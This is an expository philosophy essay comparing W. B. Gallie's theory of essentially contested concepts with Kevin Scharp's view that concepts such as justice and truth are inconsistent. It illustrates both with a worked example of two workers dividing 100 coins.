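# Essentially Contested Concepts and Inconsistent Concepts: Two Accounts of Disputes over Value Terms

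## Two explanations of disputes that never end

People have argued for centuries over what counts as justice, democracy or art. Two of the explanations philosophers have offered lead to opposite advice. W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that with some concepts, disputing the proper use is part of using the concept properly. Kevin Scharp, in *Philosophy as the Study of Defective Concepts* (2020), traces such disputes to faults in the concepts. He holds that the rules built into many of our most important concepts contradict one another or plain facts, and that we should replace those concepts for the purposes they serve badly.

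### Ana, Ben and 100 coins

Ana works eight hours on a job and Ben works two. The job pays 100 coins, and they have agreed to divide the money justly. Ana thinks a just division matches each person's contribution. She worked eight of the ten hours, so she thinks she should get 80 coins and Ben 20. Ben thinks that people work together to live, and that a just division provides for each person's needs. Their needs are the same, so he thinks each should get 50.

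Gallie found just two descriptions of social justice in popular use, and they are close to Ana's and Ben's positions. The first is based on merit, with deserving individuals receiving a due return. The second is based on co-operation, with the product shared so that everyone who co-operates can have a worthwhile life. Gallie found both in the Gospels, the first in the parable of the talents and the second in the parable of the vineyard, where labourers hired late in the day receive the same wage as those who started in the morning. Parents also teach both when they encourage a child sometimes to show its worth and sometimes to pitch in for the family.

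The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Justice* lists equality, desert and need as criteria for sharing out goods. Ben's proposal satisfies both need and equality only because the two of them need the same amount. If Ben had three children to feed, need might give him 60 coins while equality still gave him 50.

### Words, concepts, conceptions and extensions

The English word "just" and the German word *gerecht* express much the same idea, and that shared idea is, roughly, the concept. Philosophers disagree about what a concept is, and Scharp ranks the concept of a concept high among those that are probably defective. Here it is enough to follow Deigan's *Bad Concepts, Bilateral Contents* (2022) and define a concept as an ability to grasp certain contents. Someone who has the concepts *red* and *table*, for example, can understand both "There is a red table" and "There are no red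 tables".

A conception is one party's account of what a shared concept requires. The political philosopher John Rawls made the distinction between concept and conception famous and credited it to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Brun (2022) explains how it works for justice in *Re-engineering contested concepts*. On Rawls's account, institutions are just when they draw no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims to the advantages of social life. Anyone who has the concept of justice can accept this formula, but it leaves open which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. A conception of justice has to settle both questions. Ana thinks the number of hours worked is an obviously relevant difference between two people, but Ben thinks it is arbitrary when both have to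 eat. They can therefore both accept Rawls's formula and still want different divisions. Brun doubts that the distinction between concept and conception fits every such debate, because people who argue about freedom, for instance, disagree even about the core they are meant to share.

The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to. Ana thinks the extension of "just division" includes the 80–20 split but not the 50–50 split, and Ben thinks the reverse. They may still mean the same thing by "just division". Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), gives the example of two people who disagree over whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer. They disagree about the extension of "murderer", but they may agree completely about what the word means.

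### More ordinary kinds of dispute

Many disputes, such as those about facts, need no special theory. If one person says that a picture is painted in oils and another says tempera, they normally agree on what the words mean, as Gallie observed, and examining the paint can settle the matter. But if they disagree about the proper use of "work of art", examining the paint will not settle whether the picture is one.

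Other disputes come from ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) points out that "ambiguous" can mean "doubtful" or "having several meanings". Only the second sense matters here. "There is a bank in the village" may be true if "bank" means a riverbank and false if it means a place that lends money.

Vagueness is different again, because a vague word may have a single agreed meaning and still leave borderline cases. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, there is no absolute answer to whether a man 180 centimetres in height is tall. Two people who know his exact height and speak the same language perfectly can still disagree about it.

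A merely verbal dispute ends once the parties see that they are using a word in different senses. The standard example, which Chalmers retells, comes from the American philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk also moves, always keeping the trunk between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left.

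Such a dispute can arise even over a word with only one meaning. Someone who wrongly believes that "lie" covers every false statement may insist that Sue lied, while a friend who agrees about everything Sue said and believed denies it. Chalmers notes that whether a community counts an act as "torture" can greatly affect how people regard it. He calls a verbal dispute "mere" only when nothing important depends on the word.

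Ana and Ben fit none of these patterns well. They agree about the hours, the coins and their needs. Neither division is a borderline case, since Ana regards 80–20 as plainly just and Ben regards it as plainly unjust. The best way to test whether they are talking past each other is to have them replace "just" with "contribution-just" and "need-just". They would agree at once that 80–20 is contribution-just and that 50–50 is need-just, but they would still disagree about who ought to get the coins.

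That is good evidence that they disagree about more than vocabulary, but weaker evidence that they share a single concept of justice, because two people with different concepts could also quarrel over the same 30 coins. Gallie recognized that a term in endless dispute may turn out to be "radically confused", meaning that it covers two ideas people only needed to tell apart. He accepted that a defender of contested concepts has to show why a given case is different.

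### Contest or contradiction

Gallie's explanation is that "justice" belongs to a group of concepts whose proper use inevitably involves endless but genuine disputes about their proper use. He called these essentially contested concepts and set out seven conditions for them. The first is that the concept is appraisive, meaning that it credits what it applies to with some valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can reasonably rank differently. Ana puts contribution first, while Ben puts provision first. No general principle will show which of them uses the word best, but Gallie denied that this makes such arguments pointless, because an argument can have force even for someone it fails to convert. When Ana points out that she was still working six hours after Ben went home, Ben can see that this counts for something, and a wavering bystander might have good reason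 to change sides.

Scharp's explanation relies on what he calls constitutive principles. These help determine which concept a speaker is using, so if the speaker rejects one, the listener has some reason to think the speaker means something else. A concept is inconsistent when its constitutive principles contradict one another or established facts. Scharp illustrates this with an invented word, "rable", and Deigan works through the example. "Rable" applies to anything that is a table and fails to apply to anything red. A brown table is a rable and a red couch is not, and a speaker could use the word for years without trouble before meeting a red table, which both is and is not a rable. Suppose that the concept of justice likewise contains two rules, one that pay must match contribution and another that people with equal needs must receive equal shares. If Ana and Ben had worked five hours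 each, both rules would have given a 50–50 split and nobody would have noticed a problem. With eight hours and two hours, the rules conflict, as they do for the red table. The first awards Ana 80 coins and the second awards her 50. Scharp thinks philosophical debates reach deadlock because each side uses some of the concept's principles to refute the other side, which relies on the rest.

The two accounts conflict directly over justice. Gallie worked through four examples: art, democracy, social justice and adherence to a religion. Scharp names nineteen concepts that he takes to be inconsistent, among them truth, knowledge, freedom, beauty and justice. Both philosophers expect the long argument we observe, in which each side has respectable reasons and neither wins, so its length cannot decide between them. But Gallie thinks Ana and Ben are competing to carry on something of real value that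 both of them recognise, while Scharp thinks the idea of a thing called justice that philosophers can investigate is itself inconsistent.

The case for counting justice as inconsistent is so far less developed than the case for truth. Scharp has written a whole book on truth, but his 2020 paper lists justice as inconsistent without deriving a contradiction from it. The coin example leads to a contradiction only if both rules are strict. If contribution and need are only reasons for a division, and each can outweigh the other, Ana and Ben face a hard choice but not a contradiction.

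### Revising, replacing and abandoning a concept

Scharp's remedy belongs to conceptual engineering, the deliberate assessment, repair, creation or replacement of concepts. De Donato-Rodríguez (2025), in *Introduction to the special issue New Thoughts on Conceptual Engineering*, traces the term to Richard Creath, who used it in 1990 for the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's project of explication, which replaces inexact concepts with more exact ones. Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, compares the work to building bridges, since people design a concept, put it to use and evaluate how well it serves. Designing a concept is easier than getting other people to use a word in a new way, which is very hard. Chalmers reports that his own attempts to do so failed much more often than they succeeded.

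Revision is one of three main options for a conceptual engineer who finds fault with a concept. It changes the concept without replacing it. Ana and Ben might revise their idea of a just division so that needs are met first, up to some minimum, and the rest is divided by contribution. With a minimum of 20 coins each, the remaining 60 would be split 48 to 12, giving Ana 68 coins and Ben 32.

Replacement gives one or more of the old concept's jobs to new concepts. Ana and Ben could use a concept of *earned share* to settle wages and a concept of *basic provision* to settle relief in hard times, while still calling judges and referees "just". Scharp stresses that replacing a concept does not require eliminating it. His own two substitutes for truth, ascending truth and descending truth, are for theories of linguistic meaning, where he thinks the old concept produces contradictions. People who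 aren't working on such theories can keep saying "true". In his view, the concept of mass in Newton's physics is also inconsistent, yet engineers rightly use it to design bridges.

Abandonment means no longer using a word or concept at all. In *The Concept of Democracy*, Cappelen (2023) makes a case for abandoning the words "democracy" and "democratic" in most important contexts, on the grounds that they are defective and better vocabulary is easily available. If Ana and Ben abandoned "just", they would have to say what they wanted in other terms, such as "pay per hour" or "enough to live on".

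It can be hard to tell whether a concept has been revised or replaced, partly because a new concept may take over an old word. The philosopher Sally Haslanger has proposed that "woman" should express the concept of a person subordinated on the basis of stereotypical female characteristics. Scharp shows that this can be read as changing the content of an existing concept or as transferring an existing word to a different concept. People who want a new concept to take over an old social role often have reason to keep the old word. Chalmers observes that a term such as "civil union" lacks the associations and legal roles of "marriage".

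### Why the diagnosis matters

How a dispute is diagnosed affects how people should respond to it. Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over. Gallie's diagnosis favours continuing the dispute. He expected people who recognise that a concept is essentially contested to treat rival uses as having "permanent potential critical value" for their own, and to argue better as a result. But in his view, competition between these uses must plausibly help to sustain or develop what all parties value, and this benefit must be worth any harm the competition causes.

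Finding that a concept is inconsistent is a reason to repair it, but does not settle whether to do so. Scharp holds that a concept should be replaced for a particular purpose if its inconsistency interferes with that purpose. Otherwise, people may keep using it.

Ana and Ben have to divide the coins tonight whichever philosopher is right. On Gallie's view, they can split the difference at 65 and 35 and resume the argument after the next job, and neither of them has failed. On Scharp's view, they will keep having the same argument until they decide what they want the word "just" to do and find a concept that can do it. A wrong diagnosis would harm them in either case. If the concept is only contested and they repair it by writing Ana's rule into the meaning of "just", Ben can no longer call the rule unjust when it leaves a sick worker with nothing. If the concept is inconsistent and they keep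 contesting it, they may spend years refuting each other from rules that no division of the coins could satisfy.

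## Gallie's account: dispute as part of a concept's proper use

According to Gallie, a philosopher can respond in three ways when people disagree about the proper use of a term such as "work of art". The philosopher can discover a meaning that everybody will accept once they see it, propose a meaning and ask the parties to adopt it, or explain why the term has to stay in dispute. Gallie tried to do the third.

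Gallie's account competes with two explanations of endless disputes that make the arguments look worthless. In practical life, people usually attribute such a dispute to a clash of interests or tastes and regard each side's reasons as excuses. In philosophy, they are more likely to blame some deep-seated intellectual habit. Gallie accepted that some endless disputes have these causes, but he thought others were genuine, because each side has respectable arguments and evidence even though no argument can settle the matter. He used an imaginary sport to show how this could happen.

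### A championship without points or judges

Gallie imagines a championship in which the champions are whichever team plays the game best. It has no points, season or judges. A team needs some successes to show its quality, but further successes don't earn it the title. Play never stops, so another team may overtake the champions at any time. In an ordinary league, by contrast, the champions are the team with the best results, and they keep the title for a year even if they start losing.

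The game is something like skittles. All the players do is bowl at certain objects, but they can bowl with speed, direction, height, swerve or spin. Nobody can bowl with speed alone, so every team has to give some weight to every factor, but T1 specialises in speed and T2 in direction.

Every team has a core of loyal supporters. A team can also win over floating supporters by the quality of its play and by how persuasive and loud its fans are. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, and everyone can agree that it is the "effective" champion. T2's supporters can accept that T1 has more fans and still call T2 the true champions, because they think T2 plays better. Gallie stipulated that they seek converts because of this belief, not from a vulgar wish to be in the majority. The teams therefore compete both for the title and over what a team must do to deserve it.

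### The five defining conditions

Calling a team "the champions" praises it, so the concept is appraisive (Gallie's condition I). The achievement is internally complex (condition II) because good bowling has several parts, although people admire the performance as a whole. People can also describe the achievement in various ways (condition III). Before anyone has tried the different styles, it is not absurd to rank speed above direction or the reverse.

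Condition IV is that the achievement is open, meaning that it can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict. Some alleys suit fast bowling better than others. If T1 excels on a favourable alley, its supporters can say it has shown what speed bowling really is, and if it excels on an unfavourable one, they can say it has shown what speed can do even in bad conditions. Gallie also called this persistent vagueness, because someone's proper use of "the champions" today is no sure guide to their next proper use of it. This differs from the vagueness of "tall", which comes from borderline cases.

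Condition V requires each party to know that others contest its own use of the concept, and to have at least some appreciation of the criteria they apply. Gallie says that people use such a concept "both aggressively and defensively". For example, anyone who calls T2 the champions is challenging T1's claim and expects to have to defend T2's.

In a footnote, Gallie suggested why a concept needs all of the first four conditions. A librarian can shelve the same books by subject and then by date, or by date and then by subject, and it would be silly to insist that one arrangement is right without some special reason to choose it. The concept has to be appraisive because people do have a reason to insist on an order when they rank achievements: the order they choose can influence what others admire. Experience might still eventually lead everyone to accept one ranking, but openness makes this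 unlikely, because new circumstances may reveal virtues in a team's play that nobody had noticed.

Gallie acknowledged that condition I might turn out to be superfluous if someone found a concept that was complex, variously describable and open but not appraisive at all. He suspected that no such concept existed.

### Telling a contest from a confusion

People who are merely confused could meet all five conditions. T1 might be trying to bowl fast and T2 to bowl straight, in which case they are no more competing with each other than a sprinter and a high jumper are. Anyone who calls a team "the champions" believes that it plays the same game as the others and plays it better, but Gallie realised that this belief could be a delusion. He added two more conditions because the first five cannot distinguish an essentially contested concept from a "radically confused" one.

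Condition VI is a shared exemplar, a past achievement or tradition that all parties accept as authoritative and claim to continue. Suppose every team learned the game by imitating one earlier team, or a succession of them, and still regards that way of playing as the way to play. The earlier team bowled both fast and straight. T1 has concentrated on speed and T2 on direction, but both are trying to continue the earlier team's way of playing. Following an exemplar means reviving its way of playing as fully as present circumstances allow, so mechanical copying is not enough. T1 and T2 have met different difficulties and exploited different advantages, so no general principle can show which has done better. Critics have questioned whether sharing an exemplar is enough for the parties to share a concept.

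A shared exemplar might explain why the teams are rivals, but they could still stop disputing one word and award separate prizes for speed and direction. Gallie's reason for continuing the dispute is that the rivalry may keep the play so good. T1 might never have bowled so fast if it had not wanted to win over T2's supporters, and T2 had the same reason to improve its direction. Under Condition VII, it must be plausible that competition sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement in the best possible way. If it does, all the teams are justified in continuing to use the word "champions" against one another. This does not justify any one team's claim to the title. If it did, the concept would no longer be essentially contested.

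Gallie compared this with competition between scientific hypotheses, which also produces progress. Scientists have accepted methods for choosing between hypotheses, even if nobody has fully formalised them. Most scientific theories are eventually defeated conclusively, whereas no use of an essentially contested concept ever is.

In Gallie's scheme, conditions I to V define an essentially contested concept, while VI and VII justify continuing to use it. Pennanen (2021) observes in *Essentially Contested Concepts: Gallie's Thesis and Its Aftermath* that the two justifying conditions describe a situation and have no obvious bearing on a concept's content. If that is right, studying the meaning of "democracy" alone cannot show whether people should go on contesting it. They would also have to look at where their rival uses came from and what effects the rivalry has had.

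### Democracy and social justice

Gallie admitted that none of his real examples fitted the seven conditions perfectly. In discussing democracy, he set aside disputes about whether a particular country deserves to be called democratic, and theories about which arrangements will lead to democratic results. He was interested in a more basic use of the word, which is to express approval of certain political aspirations. These centre on a demand for more equality, and people have pursued them in slave and peasant revolts, national revolutions, constitutions and party programmes.

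The concept is clearly appraisive. Gallie thought that, questions of efficiency and security apart, "Is it democratic?" had become the main question to ask about any major policy. The achievement is also complex, and he gave three descriptions of what democracy primarily means:

- the power of the majority of citizens to choose and remove governments
- the equal chance of all citizens, whatever their race, creed or sex, to reach positions of political leadership
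- the continuous active participation of citizens in political life at all levels

Suppose the town of Ashby elects a council every four years and leaves all decisions to it, while the town of Barton decides most things at open meetings but has no way to vote its leaders out. People who care most about elections will call Ashby more democratic, and people who care most about participation will say Barton is.

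The power to remove a government is a difficult case for Gallie. Equal opportunity and participation come in degrees, so people can rank them differently, but this power looks like something a democracy must have. If it is an absolute requirement, Barton is not a democracy at all and there is nothing to rank. Gallie thought Westerners were confused in treating it as absolute, because they had mistaken a truth about how democracy grew in their own countries for one about democracy everywhere. He argued that a society with a great deal of equality and participation could reasonably be expected to respond to popular opinion without secret ballots or competing parties.

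Gallie offered little support for that argument. He mentioned some churches that claim to satisfy democratic demands, and governments that call themselves democratic while refusing free elections, but he did not show that any of them stayed responsive to the people they governed. Readers who think citizens must be able to dismiss their rulers have no reason from this argument to change their minds. They could still disagree about how to rank equality and participation among countries that hold free elections, so a narrower contest would remain.

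Democracy is an open concept because people raise or lower their democratic targets as circumstances change. Gallie thought that the concept's aggressive and defensive use hardly needed discussion. Its exemplar is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, or perhaps several similar traditions. He did not think the vagueness of this exemplar mattered, since many different movements claim inspiration from the French Revolution.

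Gallie was much less sure about condition VII. He asked whether competition over the word "democracy" was more likely to inflame conflict between nations than to develop the democratic tradition, and declined to predict which. Because condition VII is one of the two that distinguish an essentially contested concept from a confused one, his account leaves open whether people are justified in continuing to fight over the word.

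Social justice fits Gallie's account even less neatly. Art, religion and democracy allow an indefinite number of descriptions, but social justice has only two, merit and co-operation. Gallie thought it natural to call these liberal and socialist, though he expected to find both in any morality worthy of the name. He did not check social justice against the seven conditions or say which past achievement people like Ana and Ben would both be trying to continue.

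Gallie was interested in the idea that social justice might lie between concepts such as art and the central concepts of ethics. He doubted philosophers' usual assumption that everyone would describe those central concepts in the same way. For example, when one person calls a man a good husband, another may agree that he was faithful, sober and hard-working but still have reservations about calling him a good husband.

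Gallie thought the idea of a Christian life fitted his conditions best, although he wasn't certain that Christians had to use it against one another. He had trouble identifying the exemplar for art, because there have been many independent artistic traditions, but he suggested that in any intelligent discussion it is fairly easy to see which tradition the speakers have in mind. Pennanen notes in *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts* that Gallie later added science to his examples, with some reservations.

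### How an argument can win a supporter

Someone might object that these disputes are not rational. No argument will make everyone agree, and no principle shows who uses the concept best, so perhaps the parties are only trying to influence one another. Gallie expected some readers to call his paper a disguised betrayal of reason.

Gallie replied that people do not ordinarily require a good argument to be able to convince everyone eventually. That standard may suit science, but he thought it did not describe how people reason about religion, politics and art. Anyone who wants to impose it on those subjects has to defend it.

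Gallie responded to the lack of a principle at greater length, with what he called the logic of conversion. Suppose there is a third team, T3, and T2's style is midway between T1's and T3's. One of T2's supporters is wavering. T1 then plays superbly, or one of its fans makes a shrewd comment, and the waverer sees more fully how well T1 is carrying on the exemplar's play and changes sides. The same performance slightly shakes T2's firmer supporters, who now think their team needs to produce something comparable. T3's supporters are less shaken, but they still take notice.

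All these people can recognise that the performance counts in T1's favour, but it is decisive only for the waverer, because of what she already knew and her reasons for supporting T2. Gallie concluded that her conversion can be justified, not merely predicted by a psychologist. She has seen T1 bring out a quality she already valued in the exemplar, which is more than a fact any observer could record, such as how many skittles fell. She also understands better why she followed the exemplar in the first place.

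A political conversion might go like this. Carla lives in Ashby and tentatively thinks that democracy is mainly about elections. She values them because they give people a say in decisions that affect their lives. Ashby's elected council closes the only bus route without asking any passengers. In Barton, people discuss a similar cut at an open meeting, and the passengers suggest a cheaper timetable that saves the route. Carla decides that participation matters more than she had thought and comes to regard Barton as the more democratic town. Her neighbour still puts elections first, but he admits that the council should have asked the passengers.

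Gallie added that the waverer would not be justified in changing sides if she could stay uncommitted indefinitely. But he thought that people often have to support one side or another before they can be certain. Changing sides is then like any other unique decision, which can be more or less rational even though no general rule settles it.

This is a good answer to the claim that reasons play no part in such disputes. Carla's conversion depends on something she has learned and something she already valued, and she would not have this justification if she had merely followed the loudest crowd. Gallie's account is less successful at explaining how strong the reasons are. Pennanen points out that Gallie compares the effects of one performance on different supporters by placing the teams along a single line, with T2 in the middle. It is doubtful that styles can be ordered this way, because they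 vary in speed, direction, height, swerve and spin, and there may be no fact about which team is in the middle.

The account may also make a change of mind rational only for the person who makes it. Pennanen finds a partial safeguard in the requirement that opponents who keep their view must also recognise the argument's force. Carla couldn't justify her conversion by saying that Barton has a prettier town hall, because her neighbour would not accept this as relevant. But Pennanen warns that people can all agree that a consideration is relevant and still be mistaken. Gallie conceded that differences of attitude with no logical justification must lie behind these disputes. His account can explain why it was reasonable for Carla to change her view, but not why anyone should have started with her values.

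According to Pennanen, the political philosopher John Gray and others object that it is pointless to enter a contest nobody can win. Pennanen reports several replies. Christine Swanton points out that some conceptions can be better than others even if nobody can know which is best. Michael Stokes adds that one conception may be better than another because it serves the same values more fully without sacrificing any. Both replies apply to Ana and Ben, who cannot agree on the best division but can both reject one that gives Ana 20 coins and Ben 80, since it matches neither their contributions nor their needs. Jeremy Waldron replies that people who keep arguing may get others to take their concerns more seriously, and can keep a say in how the dispute develops.

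### Gallie's limits on his defence

Gallie called his defence of contested concepts "conditional in the extreme". Competition might frustrate the activity that the parties value. Even where the activity flourishes, it is usually hard to tell whether competition has developed it as well as possible. Successful competition may also do too much harm in other ways. Gallie admitted that his example was unusually favourable, because the main result of his sport was better bowling. He asked readers to imagine that the players and supporters ruined themselves by neglecting their proper business, or that the teams turned into savagely hostile political factions.

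Gallie also considered what might happen if people came to accept that a contest would never end. Most people who argue about democracy know they have opponents, but it is a further step to realise that they always will, because disagreement is essential to what they are doing. Gallie hoped this realisation would lead them to argue better. But he also thought that people who lost hope of converting all their opponents would lose a reason to keep talking to them, and might decide to "damn the heretics" and exterminate them.

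Gallie replied that advocates of reason have always brought danger as well as enlightenment, and that evil people prefer to eliminate their opponents quickly anyway. That may be true of fanatics, but it does not cover people who were patient only because they expected to win. He added that suppression is a possible effect of recognising that a concept is essentially contested, but has no logical bearing on his analysis. Pennanen asks why harmful effects should be irrelevant when Gallie counts a beneficial effect, better arguments, in favour of his account.

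Gallie had a partial answer. Recognising the contest can justify a reasonable person in arguing better, but nothing about the contest justifies suppression. This is about how people ought to respond, whereas whether competition sustains an achievement depends on how they actually respond, so he must count the bad effects when he applies condition VII. In a 1964 book that Pennanen quotes, Gallie expected less, namely that moderate people on each side could at least agree where the real issue lay and refuse to let the fanatics on either side obscure it.

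### Contests over pain, species and money

Writers have since applied the phrase "essentially contested concept" far beyond Gallie's examples. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, uses it to explain why doctors have so many definitions of professionalism, including an old one that stressed detachment and self-regulation. Väyrynen (2014), in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*, argues against the view, held by many philosophers, that this kind of contest reveals something special about evaluative concepts. He does so by looking for concepts that are complex, variously describable and open but not evaluative in meaning, a kind Gallie suspected did not exist.

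His main example is "painful". How painful a day is depends on at least the intensity and duration of the pain. Suppose a patient has eight hours of pain at intensity 3 on Monday, and two hours at intensity 9 on Tuesday. Multiplying hours by intensity gives 24 for Monday and 18 for Tuesday, so Monday was more painful. Someone who thinks severe pain should count for much more might square the intensity first. That gives 72 for Monday and 162 for Tuesday, so Tuesday was more painful. Both methods are coherent, and new circumstances may give people reasons to change the weights.

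One objection is that "painful" is evaluative because pain is bad. Väyrynen replies that pain may be bad without badness being part of what "painful" means. Someone who denied that a painful experience was bad might be mistaken but could still fully understand the word.

His other examples do not depend on that reply. Textbooks define money as a medium of exchange, a unit of account and a store of value, and people can weigh these functions differently when they ask whether something counts as money. Biologists also use several criteria for species. Coyotes and wolves, for instance, count as different species although they can interbreed. Väyrynen concludes that the disputes arise because a concept has several dimensions to weigh, which is true of many evaluative and non-evaluative concepts.

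If he is right about any of these cases, Gallie's suspicion was wrong, and people could have the same sort of dispute about something nobody regarded as an achievement. By Gallie's own test, someone could then maintain that condition I is superfluous.

Pennanen largely accepts the criticism but notes that it concerns only the first four conditions. He thinks that what makes contested concepts special must come from the last three, which describe how people use a concept against rivals and how they carry on a tradition. Väyrynen says that "painful" could have exemplars, such as pains that are both long and intense. But an exemplar in Gallie's sense is an achievement that people want to revive, and people don't treat pains as achievements to revive or traditions to carry on. Van der Burg (2016), in *Law as a Second-Order Essentially Contested Concept*, keeps the link with value in another way,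 by reserving the label for concepts that refer to ideals or that people can fully understand only in the light of ideals.

Pennanen's reply preserves a difference between democracy and pain, but it relies more on the conditions Gallie was least certain about. It also leaves unanswered Väyrynen's point about how such disputes end. Doctors short of painkillers may have to decide whose condition is more painful, and they can agree to put intensity first for that purpose. Väyrynen thinks people sometimes settle disputes about distributive justice in the same way, by agreeing which considerations to weigh for a particular policy. He argues that if disputes about democracy and justice are as intractable as people say, essential contestability cannot fully explain why.

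## The inconsistency account: dispute as a sign of conflicting rules

Väyrynen argues that people can agree how to weigh the parts of a concept when they have to. If so, something else must explain why disputes about justice go on for centuries. Scharp's explanation is that the rules people follow when they use the word "just" cannot all be satisfied. This explanation is attractive because it doesn't require either party to be foolish or dishonest. Ana and Ben could each reason correctly from rules they learned with the word and still reach opposite conclusions.

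### Which rules belong to a concept

The inconsistency account depends on distinguishing the rules that belong to the concept of justice from opinions about justice. Scharp (2018), in *Replies to Bacon, Eklund, and Greenough on Replacing Truth*, offers a test. Sometimes a speaker makes a claim so odd that the listener wonders whether they both mean the same thing by their words, which Scharp calls meaning reflection. If someone says that not all vixens are vixens, for example, the listener will wonder what she means by "vixen". Scharp counts a principle as constitutive of a concept when denying it prompts strong enough meaning reflection.

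Constitutive principles differ from obvious truths. Evolution may be obvious to a biologist, but when an evangelical Christian denies it, the biologist does not suspect him of meaning something else by "dog". It is less obvious that the Earth is roughly a sphere, yet people who hear of the Flat Earth Society do wonder what its members mean by "Earth". The suspicion that a speaker means something else comes in degrees. Someone in the Amazon jungle who reports a penguin outside may have to explain herself, but that is much easier than getting people to accept a contradiction.

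A speaker with a good enough reason can reject a constitutive principle and still mean what everyone else means. Scharp compares these principles to rails, which make it hard but not impossible for a train to leave the track. People are entitled to assume the principles without argument until something goes wrong, but the principles are not guaranteed to be true. Speakers can therefore be entitled to assume every principle of an inconsistent concept.

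Scharp's model of an inconsistent concept is truth. One of its principles is that if snow is white, then the sentence "Snow is white" is true. Another is that if the sentence is true, then snow is white. The same principles apply to other sentences, and anyone who denied either one would make listeners wonder what she meant by "true". Now let L be the sentence "L is not true". If L is true, then by the second principle L is not true, so L cannot be true. But if L is not true, then by the first principle L is true. Philosophers have looked for the mistake in this reasoning, known as the liar paradox, for about 2,300 years. Scharp thinks that the reasoning contains no mistake and that the contradiction comes from the concept of truth itself.

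### Why each side can refute the other

Scharp thinks that freedom, goodness, virtue and justice are inconsistent too. Some of the concepts on his list are inconsistent by themselves, and others only in combination. He gives the example of a dispute about knowledge. Suppose Dora predicts rain from a reliable barometer that she has no reason to trust. Philosophers called externalists would tend to say that she knows it will rain because her method works, while internalists would tend to say that she doesn't know because she can't tell that it works. In Scharp's view, both sides rely on principles that belong to the concept of knowledge, so each can keep refuting the other without bringing the debate closer to an end.

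Ana and Ben can do the same. Ana asks Ben to imagine two people with equal needs, one of whom works all day while the other sleeps under a tree. Equal pay seems unjust here, even to Ben. Ben asks Ana to imagine a worker who falls ill after an hour and goes home with almost nothing, which seems unjust even to her. These examples work because Ana and Ben each find the other's rule at least somewhat compelling. The sleeper would not trouble Ben if he thought contribution never mattered. We should expect this if parents teach children both ideas of justice, as Gallie observed.

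Eklund, in *Incoherentism and the Sorites Paradox*, gives a similar explanation of a puzzle about vague words. Someone 1,400 millimetres in height is not tall, and one extra millimetre never seems to turn a person who isn't tall into one who is. If we keep adding a millimetre at a time, we reach the absurd conclusion that someone 2,900 millimetres in height is not tall. Eklund thinks competent speakers are disposed to accept both that a tiny difference in height never matters and that a large one sometimes does, although these claims cannot both be true.

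He compares the speaker to an employee in a paint shop. Her instructions are to put clearly red paint in the left corner, clearly yellow paint in the right corner, and any two jars that look sufficiently alike in the same corner. If the shop stocks enough shades of orange, she cannot follow all three instructions. Until she notices the problem, she will keep moving jars back and forth. The shopkeeper may have given the same instructions for years without trouble, because the shop had no orange paint.

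Eklund thinks this explains why people go back and forth about borderline cases, and why every proposed solution to the puzzle seems unsatisfactory. Both patterns also appear in arguments about justice. The same person may favour equal shares when thinking about food but shares based on work when thinking about wages, and every well-known theory of justice faces familiar counterexamples.

Eklund also suggests that it could be reasonable to use rules that sometimes conflict, because simple rules that occasionally mislead people may serve them better overall than complicated rules that never do. "Pay people for what they do" and "treat people with the same needs alike" are easy to teach and often lead to the same decision. A rule that specified exactly what to do whenever they conflict would be much harder to learn.

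Eklund and Scharp disagree about how such rules belong to a concept. In *Reply to Beall and Priest* (2008), Eklund calls a principle meaning-constitutive, roughly, if competence with the words involves a disposition to accept it. Scharp once explained constitutive principles in a similar way, but now thinks this was a mistake. If someone denies that all vixens are vixens, we have no reason to conclude that she lacks the concept *vixen*, only that she may be using the word for something else. Eklund's version also has to allow for experts who have studied a paradox and no longer accept all the principles, but are plainly still competent. He suggests that competent speakers accept the principles by default and give them up only for a special reason.

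Scharp and Eklund also disagree about what follows from inconsistency. Scharp argues that no property can satisfy inconsistent principles, and that if they are seriously inconsistent, no property can even come close. He concludes that there is probably no such thing as justice for philosophers to study. Eklund thinks a vague word can still refer to whatever comes close enough to making its principles true, though several candidates may be equally close. If "just" worked this way, "a just division" might refer to the 65–35 split, which is 15 coins away from what each rule requires. Or there might be no fact about which of several compromises it refers to. People could then still make true statements about justice even if the rules for the word conflicted.

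### A contradiction for Ana and Ben

A resemblance to the liar paradox does not show that justice is inconsistent. For that, someone has to state the principles and derive the contradiction. Three premises are enough for Ana and Ben:

1. A division is just only if each person's share matches their contribution.
2. A division is just only if people with equal needs receive equal shares.
3. At least one of the available divisions is just.

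Ana worked eight of the ten hours, and her needs are the same as Ben's. In whichever division is just according to the third premise, Ana receives 80 coins by the first premise and 50 by the second. No division can give her both exactly 80 and exactly 50, so the three premises and the facts are inconsistent.

Without the third premise, there is no contradiction, because the first two show only that no division of these coins is just. Deigan, following the logician Gottlob Frege, makes a similar point about the phrase "round square". Nothing can be a round square, but the phrase has a meaning, and anyone who understands it can correctly believe that there are none. Unlike "round square", the concept of justice would apply to some cases, such as a 50–50 split after five hours' work each.

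So the argument needs a reason to accept the third premise. Ana and Ben both accept it, but only because each rejects one of the other two. Ana thinks there is a just division because she thinks 80–20 is just, and she could not think that if she accepted Ben's rule. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that all three premises are part of the concept.

The premise also does badly on Scharp's own test. A doctor with one dose of medicine and two dying patients might say there is no just way to choose between them. People may disagree with her, but few would wonder whether she means something unusual by "just". It would be stranger to say that no division of anything could ever be just, so perhaps it is constitutive of justice that just divisions are sometimes possible. But this weaker principle does not produce a contradiction, because the job with five hours each already satisfies it.

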